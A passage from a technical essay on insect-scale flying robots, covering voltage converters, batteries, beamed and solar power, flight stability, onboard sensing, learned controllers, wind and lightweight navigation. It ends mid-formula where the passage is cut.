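Lithium cells supply about 4 volts, but the artificial muscles of these robots need hundreds. A converter has to raise the voltage and shape the output into a wave that drives the wings. It adds weight that could otherwise go to the battery and wastes some of the battery's energy.

Karpelson and colleagues had assumed a converter efficiency of 70 percent and put the theoretical peak at 75 to 80 percent. Nine years later, the X-Wing's converter achieved about 28 percent, not counting the 15 milliwatts used by its microcontroller (a small computer on one chip). Switching and the magnetic parts caused most of the loss. A conventional small transformer weighs about 50 milligrams, more than half as much as the bare vehicle, so the team wound its own.

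Soft muscles make the conversion harder because they need higher voltages. Ren's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Towards achieving power autonomy in soft-actuated micro aerial robots*, describes a converter that turns 7 volts of direct current into a 600-volt wave at 400 cycles a second. According to Ren, it was the first onboard converter to power the takeoff of a robot with soft muscles. The 1.22-gram vehicle took off within a second with only 1 gram of direct thrust. It spun like a falling maple seed, and the spinning provided the rest of the lift and kept it upright without active control.

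Ren's summary describes a 7-volt input but no onboard battery, so the flight is evidence about the converter, not the energy source. MIT's later robot also lacked its own power supply.

Another way to raise the voltage is to connect many small batteries in series. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and CEA-Leti, a French research institute, built a chip that does this with 18 solid-state cells, whose electrolyte is solid instead of liquid. Flaherty reports in *Miniaturised solid-state batteries* that the system weighed 1.8 grams, produced up to 56.1 volts and ran continuously for more than 50 hours. The chip can also switch the cells back to parallel and recover some of the energy it sends to an actuator. In an interview with R&D World, one of the developers presented the design as an alternative to the boost converters that usually raise the voltage.

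The robot must have used very little power to last 50 hours. Even if its entire 1.8 grams had been battery, storing 450 joules per gram, its average output over that time could not have exceeded 4.5 milliwatts. The X-Wing's actuators alone use 26 to 35 milliwatts.

The voltage is also too low. At about 3.1 volts per cell, it would take about 65 cells to reach the X-Wing's 200 volts and about 190 to reach the 600 volts in Ren's thesis. Patrick Mercier, who worked on the chip, says that cutting one battery into many leaves its energy density unchanged. That may hold for 18 cells, but it is unlikely to hold for hundreds in a robot this light, because each cell needs its own casing. The switching takes tens of milliseconds, while the X-Wing completes a wingbeat in about six, so the design suits slow or occasional movements better than flight.

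### Fuel

Fuels store far more energy than batteries. Karpelson and colleagues listed theoretical values of at least 3,600 joules per gram for miniature fuel cells, 5,900 for batteries with silicon-nanowire electrodes and 18,700 for lithium-air batteries, which draw oxygen from their surroundings. These values are 8 to 42 times the one used in their model, but none was measured in a cell light enough to fly.

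A robot that burns fuel directly to move needs no battery or high-voltage converter. Methanol releases about 20,000 joules per gram, so an artificial muscle that turned only 5 percent of this into motion would get more than twice as much energy from a gram of fuel as a gram of battery holds. RoBeetle, an 88-milligram crawling robot from the University of Southern California, burns methanol vapour on the surface of a metal-alloy wire, and the heat makes the wire contract and pull the legs. The wire has to cool before it can pull again, so it can work fast enough for crawling but not for wings that beat hundreds of times a second.

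Explosions can drive actuators faster. In 2023 a Cornell University group demonstrated a small four-legged robot whose actuators burned methane and oxygen and could fire more than 100 times a second, approaching the wingbeat rate of a flapping robot. Tubes supplied the gases from outside, but a flying version would have to carry the fuel, valves and an ignition system, and the repeated explosions would make it hard to keep quiet.

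Insects can fly on fuel for minutes or hours because, as Karpelson and colleagues note, they store more energy than the robots in the model and convert it to motion more efficiently.

### What has flown on a battery

Aircraft of 2 to 3 grams have flown on batteries for years, using ordinary electric motors. AVweb's *Wing-Flapping MAV Flies* describes a 2.6-gram machine by Hiroshi Liu of Chiba University. It was about 10 centimetres long and had four plastic wings that beat up to 30 times a second. An operator steered it by infrared through a stable figure of eight. Its battery could reportedly power six minutes of flight. Hovering had not yet been demonstrated.

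The same article mentions an older Dutch machine, the DelFly Micro, which weighed about 3 grams including a camera and flew for about three minutes. It matters more for surveillance than most of the laboratory robots that came later, because it carried both its own power source and a camera at the upper end of the insect-scale range. Three minutes could be enough to look into a room, but not to follow a meeting in it.

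Rotors also work at this size. Torrone, in *Picoflyer*, describes a 3.3-gram battery-powered helicopter with two 60-millimetre rotors, one above the other, that turn in opposite directions and stabilise it without electronics. Piccolissimo, a smaller aircraft from the University of Pennsylvania's ModLab, spins its whole body in flight. According to the South African technology site htxt, one version weighs 2 grams and measures 28 millimetres across but cannot steer, while a steerable version weighs 4.5 grams and measures 39 millimetres. ModLab puts the payload at about a gram and suggests carrying a camera or atmospheric sensors.

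Motors are therefore still usable at 2 grams, and power autonomy is easier to achieve with them than with the artificial muscles used in most recent insect-scale research. But the motor-driven machines are less capable in other ways. Liu's had not hovered, the smallest Piccolissimo cannot be steered, and none of these accounts describes a machine that steadies itself with a processor and sensors like the MIT robot's.

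Robots with artificial muscles have done much less on batteries. In 2023 Takashi Ozaki and colleagues got a 2.1-gram flapping robot with an onboard battery into the air, but the flight was brief and uncontrolled. The flight showed that a small battery can deliver enough power for takeoff when the muscles are efficient. A useful flight would also need spare lift for control and enough energy to stay up longer.

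In 2025 ZME Science listed only three robots weighing less than a gram that had ever flown without a tether. All three received their power from outside, one from a laser, one from bright lamps and one from a magnetic field.

Larger flapping machines avoid most of these difficulties. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* reports that *AirPulse*, the butterfly-like robot, weighs about 24 grams without its battery and 26 with it. The battery makes up less than a tenth of the robot's weight, but at about 2 grams it weighs more than the whole MIT robot.

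### Power by laser, radio, magnetism and sound

A small robot can get more power from a beam than from a battery that weighs as much as the beam's receiver. James, Iyer and colleagues describe the laser-powered RoboFly, which weighed 190 milligrams. Its electronics made up 104 milligrams of that, more than half, and produced over 200 volts at up to 170 cycles a second. The laser emitted infrared light at 976 nanometres, which people cannot see.

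An invisible laser beam would not reveal the robot to the naked eye, but it would be dangerous to people's eyes. Many countries limit laser pointers to between 1 and 5 milliwatts for this reason. A flying robot of this size needs on the order of 100 milliwatts after the solar cell's losses, so the laser must be stronger than that. Any wall, piece of furniture or passer-by between the laser and the robot would also cut off the power, even if the laser could track the robot, which RoboFly's could not.

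Radio waves are easier to spread over a room. In 2021 Ozaki and colleagues reported in *Nature Electronics* that a 1.8-gram flapping robot could take off on power received by radio. But a robot that needed 1 watt, with an antenna that collected all the radio power falling on 10 square centimetres, would need radio waves carrying 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full sunlight. International guidelines recommend a limit of 10 watts per square metre for continuous public exposure to microwaves.

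Radio waves spread out, so the power needed rises with distance. At 5 metres, a transmitter that concentrated its output a hundredfold towards this robot would need about 3 kilowatts, several times the output of a household microwave oven. A fixed transmitter with a narrower beam would need less power, but it would have to track the robot as a laser does. Either transmitter would be much larger, heavier and easier to detect than the robot.

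Sending power by magnetic field may be safer for people. *Power and Actuation Autonomy for Flapping Wing Insect-scale Robots*, a University of Washington thesis, describes a pair of matched coils that do this and calls the method more than adequate for these robots and safe for humans. It also reports that the onboard electronics could vary thrust smoothly enough to control roll and altitude. However, at distances greater than the coil's size, the field weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so it would be about a thousand times weaker for a robot ten times as far away.

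A much lighter robot from the University of California, Berkeley, takes both power and steering from an external magnetic field. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *UC Berkeley engineers create sub-centimeter wireless flying robot* (2025) gives its weight as 21 milligrams and its diameter as less than a centimetre. The changing field spins a four-bladed rotor that carries two small magnets, and operators could direct the robot to a target. It can be so light because it needs no battery, converter or actuator of its own, but it cannot leave the field.

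Sound can do the same for even smaller objects. Live Science's *Scientists build tiny robots without motors that can fly using sound waves* covers work published in August 2026 on devices with hollow chambers. Sound of the right frequency makes the air in a chamber resonate and shoot out in a jet. One of these flyers weighs 150 micrograms and produces 4.9 times its weight in thrust, so it could carry well under a milligram of equipment, less than any of the MIT robot's sensors weighs.

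All of these methods could be useful in a laboratory, factory or greenhouse whose owner installs the transmitters. Someone using them for covert surveillance would first need access to the place or a clear view into it, and could then often leave a conventional recording device there more easily.

### Flying on sunlight

Sunlight needs no transmitter, but it is too weak to power the X-Wing through the solar cells it carried. The six cells, weighing 60 milligrams in total, yield about 46 milliwatts in full sun (1,000 watts per square metre), but the robot uses 110 to 120 milliwatts on average.

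The gap is wider than the averages suggest because the robot's power demand rises and falls within each wingbeat, and its solar cells must meet the peaks. Jafferis and colleagues tried several light levels, and the robot flew when the cells could supply 150 milliwatts but not when they could supply only 140. It needed light about three times as intense as full sunlight, from halogen and LED lamps that together covered the wavelengths the cells could use.

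These flights lasted about half a second, and the robot rose at most 12 centimetres before it left the lit area. The experiment showed that an insect-scale robot could lift all the equipment it needed to fly on power from light, but it did not test endurance.

More solar cells would bring the X-Wing closer to outdoor flight. If they took up all of its spare payload, about 70 milligrams, the array would yield about 99 milliwatts in full sun, which is still less than the robot used without the added weight. The larger panel could also disturb the air around the wings. Jafferis and colleagues calculated that a version about 26 percent longer could fly in one and a half times full sunlight, and they expected further improvements to the electronics and actuators to allow continuous outdoor flight.

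The MIT robot is much further from flying on solar power. At the same output per gram of solar cell, it would need almost 4 grams of cells in full sun, three times its own weight, not counting the power needed to lift them.

CoulombFly has crossed this threshold. The 4.21-gram craft, built at Beihang University in Beijing, flew for an hour in natural sunlight of about 920 watts per square metre. It consumed 0.568 watts, but its motor and rotor used only about 0.14 of that. Most of the rest presumably goes into producing the high voltage, which would mean its electronics lose about as large a share of the power as the X-Wing's. It still lifts 7.4 grams per watt, three times as much as the X-Wing.

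New Atlas wrote that CoulombFly "can fly all day if the sun's shining". Its hour-long flight makes this plausible, but the parts would also have to last and the sunlight would have to stay near its midday strength. A cloud can cut the light to a fifth or less. CoulombFly is also too heavy to count as an insect-scale robot, and its wide rotor would be easy to see in the bright conditions it needs.

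### Indoor light

Ordinary indoor lighting is too weak to power solar flight. Offices typically have about 500 lux at desk height, which for white LED light is roughly 1.7 watts per square metre, or one six-hundredth of full sunlight. If the X-Wing's solar array converted this light as efficiently as sunlight, it would yield about 0.08 milliwatts, or about 1/1,500 of what the robot needs to fly.

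The real yield would probably be lower still. The cells have three layers in series, each absorbing a different range of wavelengths, and LED lamps produce almost no infrared, which the lowest layer needs. Cells designed for indoor light would do better, but even with perfectly efficient cells, the X-Wing would need a square panel about 26 centimetres on a side, and CoulombFly would need one about 58 centimetres on a side. Panels that size would be far too heavy for either craft to carry and would make it conspicuous.

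Direct sun near a window and the light under a very strong lamp are bright enough to be exceptions, but a robot that depended on either could not cross the rest of the room.

Indoor light could still recharge a battery slowly while a robot is stationary. In an eight-hour working day, the X-Wing's array would collect about 2.2 joules under office lighting. If none were lost in storage, that energy would power 19 seconds of flight. The array's output could also run a very low-power sensor for as long as the lights stayed on.

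## How a gram-scale robot senses its motion and stays stable

A winged robot falls over unless something keeps correcting its tilt, even if it has unlimited power. Its wings push along the axis of its body, so when the body leans, part of the lift pulls the robot sideways and less holds it up.

### Why a hovering robot tips over

A slight imbalance between the wings is enough to start a fall. Flapping robots under a gram have a moment of inertia (resistance to being turned) of less than 100 gram-square-millimetres, according to *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2025), a paper on MIT's 750-milligram robot. If the lift on one side of that robot exceeded that on the other by 5 percent of the robot's weight, and both forces acted a centimetre from the centre, the robot would lean by 45 degrees within about a fifth of a second,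 or 70 wingbeats.

Smaller robots have even less time. Fuller, Yu and Talwekar (2022) note in *A gyroscope-free visual-inertial flight control and wind sensing system* that angular acceleration rises in inverse proportion to length. A robot a tenth as long would therefore tip over about three times as fast.

When a robot leans, it slides sideways, and air drag on its wings, which usually sit above its centre of mass, rotates the body back upright. But the drag depends on the robot's speed, not its tilt. The robot is still moving sideways when it becomes upright, so the drag keeps turning it and tips it over the other way.

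With *θ* for the tilt, *v* for the sideways speed and *g* for gravity, a simplified version of this motion is:

*dv*/*dt* = *gθ* and *d*²*θ*/*dt*² = −*kv*

Here *k* expresses how strongly drag turns the body. Whatever its value, the equations give an oscillation in which each swing is about six times as large as the last. A lean of 1 degree becomes 6 degrees the other way and then 37 degrees back. The equations leave out damping, which removes some of this motion in real robots, but the oscillation still grows in the more complete model that Fuller and colleagues use.

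The controller therefore has to act many times within each swing. In a 2025 paper, Hsiao and colleagues slowed the controller to see how many updates a second the 750-milligram robot needed. Above 200 a second, accuracy varied but every flight succeeded. At 50 a second, the position error grew by 472 percent and the success rate for sharp turns fell by 60 percent. At 50 updates a second, the robot beats its wings six or seven times between corrections, and in a somersault at its top speed of 2,030 degrees a second, it would turn about 40 degrees.

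### Damping without sensors

Passive damping is an alternative to feedback. Light sails above and below the body resist rotation and can make the oscillation die out without sensors or a processor. The review *Recent Advances in the Application of Piezoelectric Materials in Microrobotic Systems* describes a flapping robot that Teoh and colleagues stabilised this way, although it still relied on a tracking camera for height control. The spinning MIT robot in Ren's thesis and the 3.3-gram Picoflyer helicopter also stayed upright without active control.

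However, sails take away some of a robot's control over its movements. Yu, Tran and colleagues (2025) say in *TinySense*, a paper on lightweight flight sensors, that air dampers leave a robot with an unwanted steady oscillation, and that attempts to get the same damping from wing arrangement remain unproven. Sails also catch the wind. A damped robot might suit tasks like drifting through still air to sample gas, but it would be a poor camera platform.

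The wings provide some damping, and designers need to know how much before they can choose a controller. In *Research on motion damping of insect-like aircraft for longitudinal flight dynamics analysis*, Chen (2026) developed a faster way to estimate this damping for flexible wings and checked the results in a wind tunnel and on a turntable. The robot still needs a controller, but better estimates make it easier to design.

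### The control loop of the MIT robot

The 1.29-gram MIT robot uses active feedback. Its processor combines readings from three onboard sensors in three stages to work out how the robot is moving.

The first sensor is a 14-milligram inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation with a gyroscope and acceleration with an accelerometer 480 times a second. The second, a 13-milligram time-of-flight sensor, measures the distance to the ground by timing reflected light. The third, a 90-milligram optical-flow sensor, measures how fast the image of the ground moves. The processor, a two-core microcontroller, weighs 7 milligrams.

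These four parts weigh 124 milligrams in total, out of 244 for the whole package. Circuit boards and small components make up the rest, so shrinking the chips alone could remove only about half the mass. Some of the board weight also protects the inertial sensor, which Hsiao and colleagues mounted on fibreglass 0.4 millimetres thick because vibration and heat disturb its readings.

The first stage of the calculation estimates the robot's orientation. A gyroscope responds quickly, but small errors build up as the processor sums the readings. An accelerometer gives a noisier indication of which way is down, but over time it can correct the gyroscope's errors. A complementary filter combines the two, relying on the gyroscope for fast changes and on the accelerometer for slow ones.

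The second stage estimates height with a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts the robot's next state from a physical model and corrects the prediction with a measurement. The prediction uses the lift the controller has just commanded. The filter also needs the orientation from the first stage, because a leaning robot measures the distance to the ground along a slanted line.

The third stage estimates sideways velocity with another Kalman filter, and it depends on both earlier results. Optical flow mixes two kinds of motion, as a formula in Yu and colleagues' paper makes clear:

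*Ω* = *ω* − *v*/*z*

Here *Ω* is the measured flow, *ω* is the robot's rotation rate, *v* is its sideways speed and *z* is its height. When a robot 10 centimetres up flies sideways at 20 centimetres a second, the image moves as fast as it would if the robot were rotating at 115 degrees a second. To find the speed, the processor has to subtract the rotation rate from the measured flow and multiply the result by the height. It then adds up the speed over time to estimate position.

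Splitting the work into three stages takes much less computation than estimating everything at once with a single filter, because it keeps the matrices to two-by-two. The split also makes it easier to handle sensors that take readings at different rates.

The controller compares the estimated state with the desired one and calculates how much lift each of the four wing modules should produce. It repeats this 480 times a second, about three times every two wingbeats. All of this uses less than a quarter of one core's capacity.

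At their highest load, the electronics consume 120 milliwatts, or 6 percent of the 2.04 watts that the artificial muscles use in a hover. This is below the 10 percent limit that Hsiao and colleagues had set. They expect that a voltage regulator weighing less than 5 milligrams would halve the processor's share. Keeping this robot stable therefore takes little power. The mass is a greater burden, since the package weighs more than the entire laser-powered RoboFly.

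### What each flight demonstrated

The robot's flights differed in where the computing was done and whether a person gave commands. All of them used power supplied through a wire. The table gives root-mean-square errors, an average that weights large errors more heavily. Motion capture measured these errors but did not help the robot fly.

| Flight | Duration (s) | Computing | Top speed (cm/s) | Sideways error (cm) | Height error (cm) |
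|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover at 7.5 cm | 10 | onboard | – | 2.17 | 0.32 |
| Between two points 30 cm apart | 7 | onboard | 19.8 | 2.21 | 0.57 |
| Hover at 5 cm | 12 | off-board | – | 3.24 | 0.25 |
| Hover at 10 cm | 12 | off-board | – | 3.65 | 0.26 |
| Between two points 40 cm apart | 7 | off-board | 68.4 | 4.52 | 0.78 |
| Figure of eight, 22 by 10 cm | 7 | off-board | – | 2.19 | 0.29 |
| Circle, 18 cm across | 7 | off-board | 59.3 | 6.09 | 0.34 |

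Only the first two flights had both sensing and computing on board, and they were the least demanding of their kind. The onboard two-point flight covered a shorter distance at less than a third of the top speed of the off-board version, so its smaller error does not mean that the onboard processor controlled the robot better. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that moving the computing on board had little effect on accuracy, while replacing motion capture with onboard sensors increased the hovering error by 65 percent.

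Even in the onboard flights, the processor's commands had to leave the robot and come back through the wire as high-voltage drive signals.

In the 30-second sunflower flight, which used a joystick and a desktop computer, the robot passed over a curved obstacle without a new command. Its distance sensor detected the rise, and the controller kept the robot's height above the surface constant. The operator then raised the robot before guiding it to the flower, partly because the petals could confuse the optical-flow sensor. A second flight with the same set-up covered a path of similar length in 15 seconds, with the obstacles closer together, and the robot adjusted to the flower's height by itself. The group made a third flight outside the motion-capture arena to check reliability.

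The operator chose the route, and a person who can see both the robot and the flower can also correct errors in the robot's estimate of its position. The landing is therefore good evidence of stable flight outside the arena, but weaker evidence that the robot estimated its position accurately.

Zewe's announcement for MIT describes a robot "with onboard sensors and computation" that can land on a sunflower, so readers could easily assume that the onboard processor controlled the landing. EconoTimes' *MIT Robot Flies With Onboard Sensors and Flight Control* (November 2026) describes the flights separately and mentions both the joystick and the outside computer. Its figures for the robot and its flights match those in the earlier preprint.

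### How position errors grow

The robot has no sensor that measures its position directly, so it estimates position by adding up its speed over time. Even a small constant error in speed makes the position error grow. Hsiao and colleagues report a drift of about 0.5 centimetres a second, which would add up to 30 centimetres after one minute and 3 metres after ten. An error of 30 centimetres might be acceptable in the middle of a room, but one of 3 metres could put the robot on the wrong side of a wall.

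The robot drifted an average of 2 centimetres during a 12-second hover at a height of 5 centimetres. If it kept drifting in the same direction at that rate, it would be 10 centimetres off after one minute and 1 metre off after ten. If the errors were random and partly cancelled out, it would be only about 14 centimetres off after ten minutes. The one- and ten-minute figures are extrapolated from flights of at most 30 seconds.

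The drift could be worse at greater heights because, in the formula for optical flow, a given error in the measured image motion produces a speed error proportional to height. The robot hovered 5 to 10 centimetres above the floor, while a robot watching people would probably need to fly at a metre or more. Doubling the height from 5 to 10 centimetres increased the total sideways error by only 12.7 percent, much less than expected from the formula alone, but that range is too small to predict the error at room height.

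The robot's estimate of its orientation also drifts, by about 1.2 degrees a second according to Hsiao and colleagues, which would add up to 72 degrees in a minute. If most of this is in heading, the robot could stay upright but lose track of which way it faces, because an accelerometer can detect a lean but not a turn around the vertical axis. The 750-milligram robot could not turn itself around that axis at all, so a surveillance robot like it would have trouble keeping a camera pointed at its subject.

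More accurate sensors would slow the drift, but only an outside reference, such as a recognised landmark, can remove it. For navigation, Hsiao and colleagues expect to need more sensors and a higher-level program that locates the robot in its surroundings.

### Earlier sensors and lighter packages

Harvard's RoboBee made the first controlled flight of an insect-scale robot in 2013. According to Jafferis and colleagues, it weighed 80 milligrams and could carry only 40 milligrams more, so its power supply and controller had to stay off the robot. Researchers then began to replace the external cameras with onboard sensors, one measurement at a time. *Recent Advances in the Application of Piezoelectric Materials in Microrobotic Systems* lists an image sensor for height, a 22-milligram magnetometer for pitch and yaw, and, for rotation rate, a light sensor modelled on the ocelli, the simple eyes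 on top of an insect's head.

Helbling's Harvard thesis, *Sensing and Power Autonomy for an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2019), describes hovering flights in which a gyroscope kept the RoboBee upright, and later flights in which a distance sensor controlled its height. The sensors had to weigh less than 50 milligrams and use less than 10 milliwatts. The flights showed that each kind of sensor could work on a vibrating, insect-sized robot, but an outside system still had to supply the measurements the onboard sensor did not.

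Combining the sensors was harder. A sensor package from 2022 weighed 187 milligrams and used 21 milliwatts. TinySense reduced this to 78.4 milligrams and about 15 milliwatts, mainly by replacing the laser rangefinder with a pressure sensor and using a lighter camera for optical flow. A robot much smaller than MIT's might be able to lift a package that light.

However, TinySense has not controlled an insect-scale robot. Yu and colleagues mounted it on a Crazyflie drone, which steered with its own sensors while TinySense recorded data. In each of three flights, the drone rose to 1 metre, flew 1 metre forward and landed. They later ran the estimator on a desktop computer and compared the result with motion capture. The errors were 1.6 degrees in pitch, 18.6 centimetres a second in speed and 13.6 centimetres in height.

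The height error alone is greater than the MIT robot's hovering height. A pressure sensor saves weight, but air pressure changes by only about a hundredth of a percent per metre of height, so small pressure changes in the room can look like movement. The 78.4 milligrams also exclude the processor. Yu and colleagues estimate that calculating optical flow would add 5.5 milliwatts, bringing the total to about 21 milliwatts, roughly the 20 they consider feasible for a 150-milligram RoboFly.

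The propellers also shook the gyroscope faster than its 100 readings a second could capture, so the vibration appeared in the data as slower movement that had not happened. A filter that removed everything above 42 cycles a second fixed most of this. A robot that flaps its wings 330 times a second faces the same risk, but too strong a filter delays the readings that the controller needs to keep the robot upright.

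MIT solved the weight problem from the other direction, with a sensor package three times as heavy as TinySense and a robot strong enough to carry it. Hsiao and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed partly because they tried to fit electronics to existing robots. That is convincing for a robot of about a gram, but it does not help much at 100 milligrams. (A later section examines a Chinese military university's account of its own self-stabilising robot.)

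Fuller and colleagues propose a way to stabilise robots weighing only 10 milligrams. Their package has a 2-milligram accelerometer, a 1-milligram camera and a 3.2-milligram processor, and would use less than 0.2 milliwatts. It uses the accelerometer instead of a gyroscope. The accelerometer detects air drag, from which the processor estimates how fast the robot is moving through the air and, with a model of the robot's behaviour, how far it is leaning.

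This method works better on smaller robots because drag affects them more. Fuller and colleagues calculate that a 10-milligram robot could measure its airspeed with an error of about 8 centimetres a second, compared with 34 for a Crazyflie, even though the Crazyflie has a better accelerometer. They tested the method in simulation and on a 30-gram drone because no 10-milligram robot was available. The stated mass omits the circuit board and small components, which typically add 25 percent. The camera they weighed uses too much power, so they expect to combine its optics with a more efficient chip.

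Future robots may also sense the motion of their own wings. *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages (2026)* describes sensors, built into a wing hinge and an actuator, that tracked the wing's sweep to within 0.44 degrees and its pitch to within 2.44 degrees. The hinge sensor can also detect when the wing hits something, which could give the controller time to prevent damage. The paper presents this as a first step towards onboard control and notes that the most agile manoeuvres still depend on cameras outside the robot.

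### Learned flight controllers

The fastest flights by an insect-scale robot came from a learned controller that depended on motion capture. In their 2025 paper, Hsiao and colleagues started with a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly plans a stretch of flight, checks the plan against the limits of the robot's muscles and carries out only the first step before planning again. They used simulations to find how far disturbances could push the robot off its path before the controller could no longer bring it back. These limits defined a "tube" of safe states around the path.

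Planning this way takes too much computation to repeat hundreds of times a second, so the group trained a small neural network to imitate the planner, using examples from throughout the tube. The network took only a few microseconds per decision on a desktop processor and ran 1,000 times a second. If the robot left the tube, a simpler controller took over and landed it.

With this controller, the 750-milligram robot reached 197 centimetres a second, more than four times the previous record for robots under a gram. It also did ten somersaults in 11 seconds with a position error of about 2.5 centimetres, even though its power wire sometimes wrapped around it. In an MIT News article, Kevin Chen said its speed, acceleration and pitching angle were comparable to those of insects.

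That comparison covers how the robot moves but not how it senses. Six cameras tracked it about 400 times a second, and an outside computer ran the network. The 1.29-gram robot has flown at up to 68 centimetres a second using onboard sensors, and at up to 20 centimetres a second using an onboard processor as well. These speeds may not be its limits, but they are a better guide to what a robot can now do outside a laboratory arena.

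The computing should be easier to move on board than the sensing. The network had 128 neurons in its middle layer, but the robot could still fly with only 8. Shrinking the layer cut the computation more than 92-fold and increased the position error by 126 percent. A network that small would fit on a chip weighing tens of milligrams. But each network learns a particular manoeuvre, so a robot would need several networks and a program to choose between them. The networks would also have to work with onboard estimates, which drift and are noisier than motion capture.

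### Wind and drafts

Wind disturbs small flyers more because they have less weight for each square centimetre of wing. Based on measurements that Fuller and colleagues collected, a sudden 1 metre-per-second wind would accelerate a Crazyflie at about 0.4 metres per second squared, an 80-milligram RoboBee at 2.5, and their proposed 10-milligram robot at 4.9, which is half the acceleration of gravity.

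To stay in place, a robot has to lean into the wind so that part of its lift opposes the drag. A wind of 1 metre a second produces drag on the RoboBee equal to about a quarter of its weight, so it has to lean 14 degrees. At 3 metres a second, it would have to lean 37 degrees and produce 26 percent more lift than in still air. A RoboBee with a lift-to-weight ratio of 1.3, the minimum that Hsiao and colleagues recommend for accurate flight, would need all its lift to stay in place at about 3.3 metres a second, with none left for gusts.

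Air in an office usually moves at 0.1 to 0.2 metres a second, but it can exceed 1 metre a second near a fan, vent or open window. Outdoors, a light breeze, just strong enough to feel on the face, blows at 1.6 to 3.3 metres a second, and a gentle breeze at up to 5.4. A robot limited to 0.2 metres a second, the speed of MIT's fully onboard flight, could make little headway against an ordinary draft. At 0.68 metres a second it could cross most rooms, but a light breeze would carry it away.

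Insect-scale robots have coped with stronger wind in the laboratory. An earlier robot hovered in wind of 0.6 metres a second with an error of 2.4 centimetres. The 750-milligram robot made repeated sharp turns in wind of 1.6 metres a second, blowing at 45 degrees to its path. Its controller had no advance information about the wind, but the robot completed all five flights with an average error of 4.58 centimetres, compared with about 2.9 in still air.

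These tests show that the muscles can produce the necessary forces and that a controller can direct them quickly enough. Motion capture still supplied the robot's true position, so the tests do not show that a robot could do this by itself. Wind makes onboard estimation harder because the robot no longer moves as expected from the lift command. The 2026 MIT experiments included no gust test.

Laboratory fans also produce milder gusts than a robot would meet outdoors. According to *Bees with attitude*, a study of bees in directed gusts, air near the ground is highly turbulent even away from buildings and plants. *PPO-Based Reinforcement Learning Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot* finds that existing methods of handling gusts work reasonably well in light wind but less well in stronger wind. Larger flapping robots have a wider margin for coping with wind. The DelFly Nimble, a Dutch robot of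 about 29 grams, can fly forward at 7 metres a second and sideways at 4, according to *Flying Into the Wind*.

The shape of the wing stroke can also help. *Flying Into the Wind* combines simulations of fruit flies with experiments on the DelFly Nimble, and finds that flyers whose wings sweep in a raised V turn passively into a gust. This makes the controller's job easier, but the robot still needs enough thrust to stop drifting.

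Real insects are better at sensing and responding to wind. Fuller, in *Biology-Inspired Intelligence in the Design, Control, and Power Systems*, explains that a fruit fly combines two imperfect measurements. It senses its airspeed very quickly, but air currents make that a poor guide to its speed over the ground. Its eyes estimate ground speed better, though with more noise. Adding the two responses lets the fly react quickly and correct for the wind.

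When researchers hit 92 fruit flies with a sudden puff of air in a wind tunnel, the flies first moved with it even more than a passive particle would have, then compensated and briefly overshot. The controller that Fuller and colleagues designed for a 10-milligram robot behaved similarly in simulation, taking just over a second to counter a steady change in wind.

*Wing Kinematics-Based Flight Control Strategy in Insect-Inspired Flight Systems* notes that insects also recover from large disturbances within several wingbeats by continually adjusting how their wings move. The 750-milligram robot can change its thrust within 3 milliseconds, so its muscles are fast enough for similar corrections. The 1.29-gram robot carries an accelerometer and an optical-flow sensor, the same kinds of sensor that Fuller and colleagues use to estimate wind, but its estimators do not calculate wind speed.

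## Navigation and recognition with a milliwatt computer

A robot that can keep itself level still needs someone to tell it where to go. When the MIT robot flew to the sunflower, the person with the joystick chose the route, recognised the flower and decided when to land. Without that person, a robot has to keep track of its position, avoid collisions, recognise its target and turn back while it still has enough energy to get home.

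### Why detailed maps do not fit

Larger robots often find their position by simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The program picks out distinctive points in the camera images, estimates their positions from how they shift as the robot moves, and stores them in a map. It uses this map to estimate the robot's own position. The map and the robot's estimated position depend on each other and both contain errors, so the program has to track the uncertainty and correct the whole map when the robot returns to a familiar place.

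*Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) estimates that mapping a few tens of square metres takes hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes of memory. The main chip on a Crazyflie drone has 192 kilobytes. When researchers at Delft University of Technology ran a popular mapping program on video from one of their test halls, the map took up about 600 megabytes, more than 3,000 times the Crazyflie chip's memory. The program also fully used two cores of a desktop processor.

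Much smaller maps are possible. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) cites a tiny flying robot that navigates with 500 kilobytes of memory on a low-power chip, but only within an area of 4 by 5 metres. If memory grew in proportion to the area, a 200-square-metre office floor would need 5 megabytes.

### Retracing a route from stored views

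Ants and bees travel long distances without a computer that could hold such a map. They use path integration, adding up the distance and direction of each movement to estimate where home is. This works almost anywhere, but its errors accumulate. The insects also remember what important places look like. These remembered views do not drift, but they help only near the places where the insect saw them.

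Van Dijk and colleagues combined the two on a 56-gram version of the Crazyflie with a panoramic camera. The method works as follows:

1. On the way out, the drone estimates its movement from optical flow, height and rotation. It stores the route as a chain of short straight lines, at 2 bytes each.
2. Every metre or two, it takes a panoramic image and averages each column of pixels into a single brightness value. It keeps only the eight lowest frequencies of the resulting curve, which reduces the view to 16 bytes. That is enough to record the rough pattern of light and dark around the horizon.
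3. On the way back, it uses path integration to fly to roughly where it stored the most recent view.
4. It compares that view with what the camera now sees, calculates which movement would make the two more alike, and moves that way.
5. It then resets its estimated position to the stored one, which removes most of the accumulated error, and starts on the next stretch.

In a test with a single stored view, the drone started up to about 2 metres away and got within about half a metre of the right place in eight of nine attempts. It then retraced a 56-metre route using 31 stored views, which took up 0.65 kilobytes in total. At that rate, 192 kilobytes could hold a route of more than 16 kilometres, but the battery limited the tests to about 100 metres. The 100-metre test consisted of repeated trips along a 5-metre line, so it is better evidence that the method stops drift than that it works over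 100 metres of varied surroundings.

The drone has to return by the same route, even if a shorter one exists, and it cannot avoid new obstacles. In a corridor with uniform walls, it cannot use the views to correct errors in its position along the corridor.

### Learning the way home

Ou and colleagues, from the same laboratory, removed the need to retrace the route. Their method, Bee-Nav, copies the short flights that honeybees make around the hive before they first go foraging. The drone flies loops around its starting point and takes panoramic images. Path integration provides a label for each image, the direction and distance home as seen from the drone:

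**L** = *R*(−*ψ*)(−**p**)

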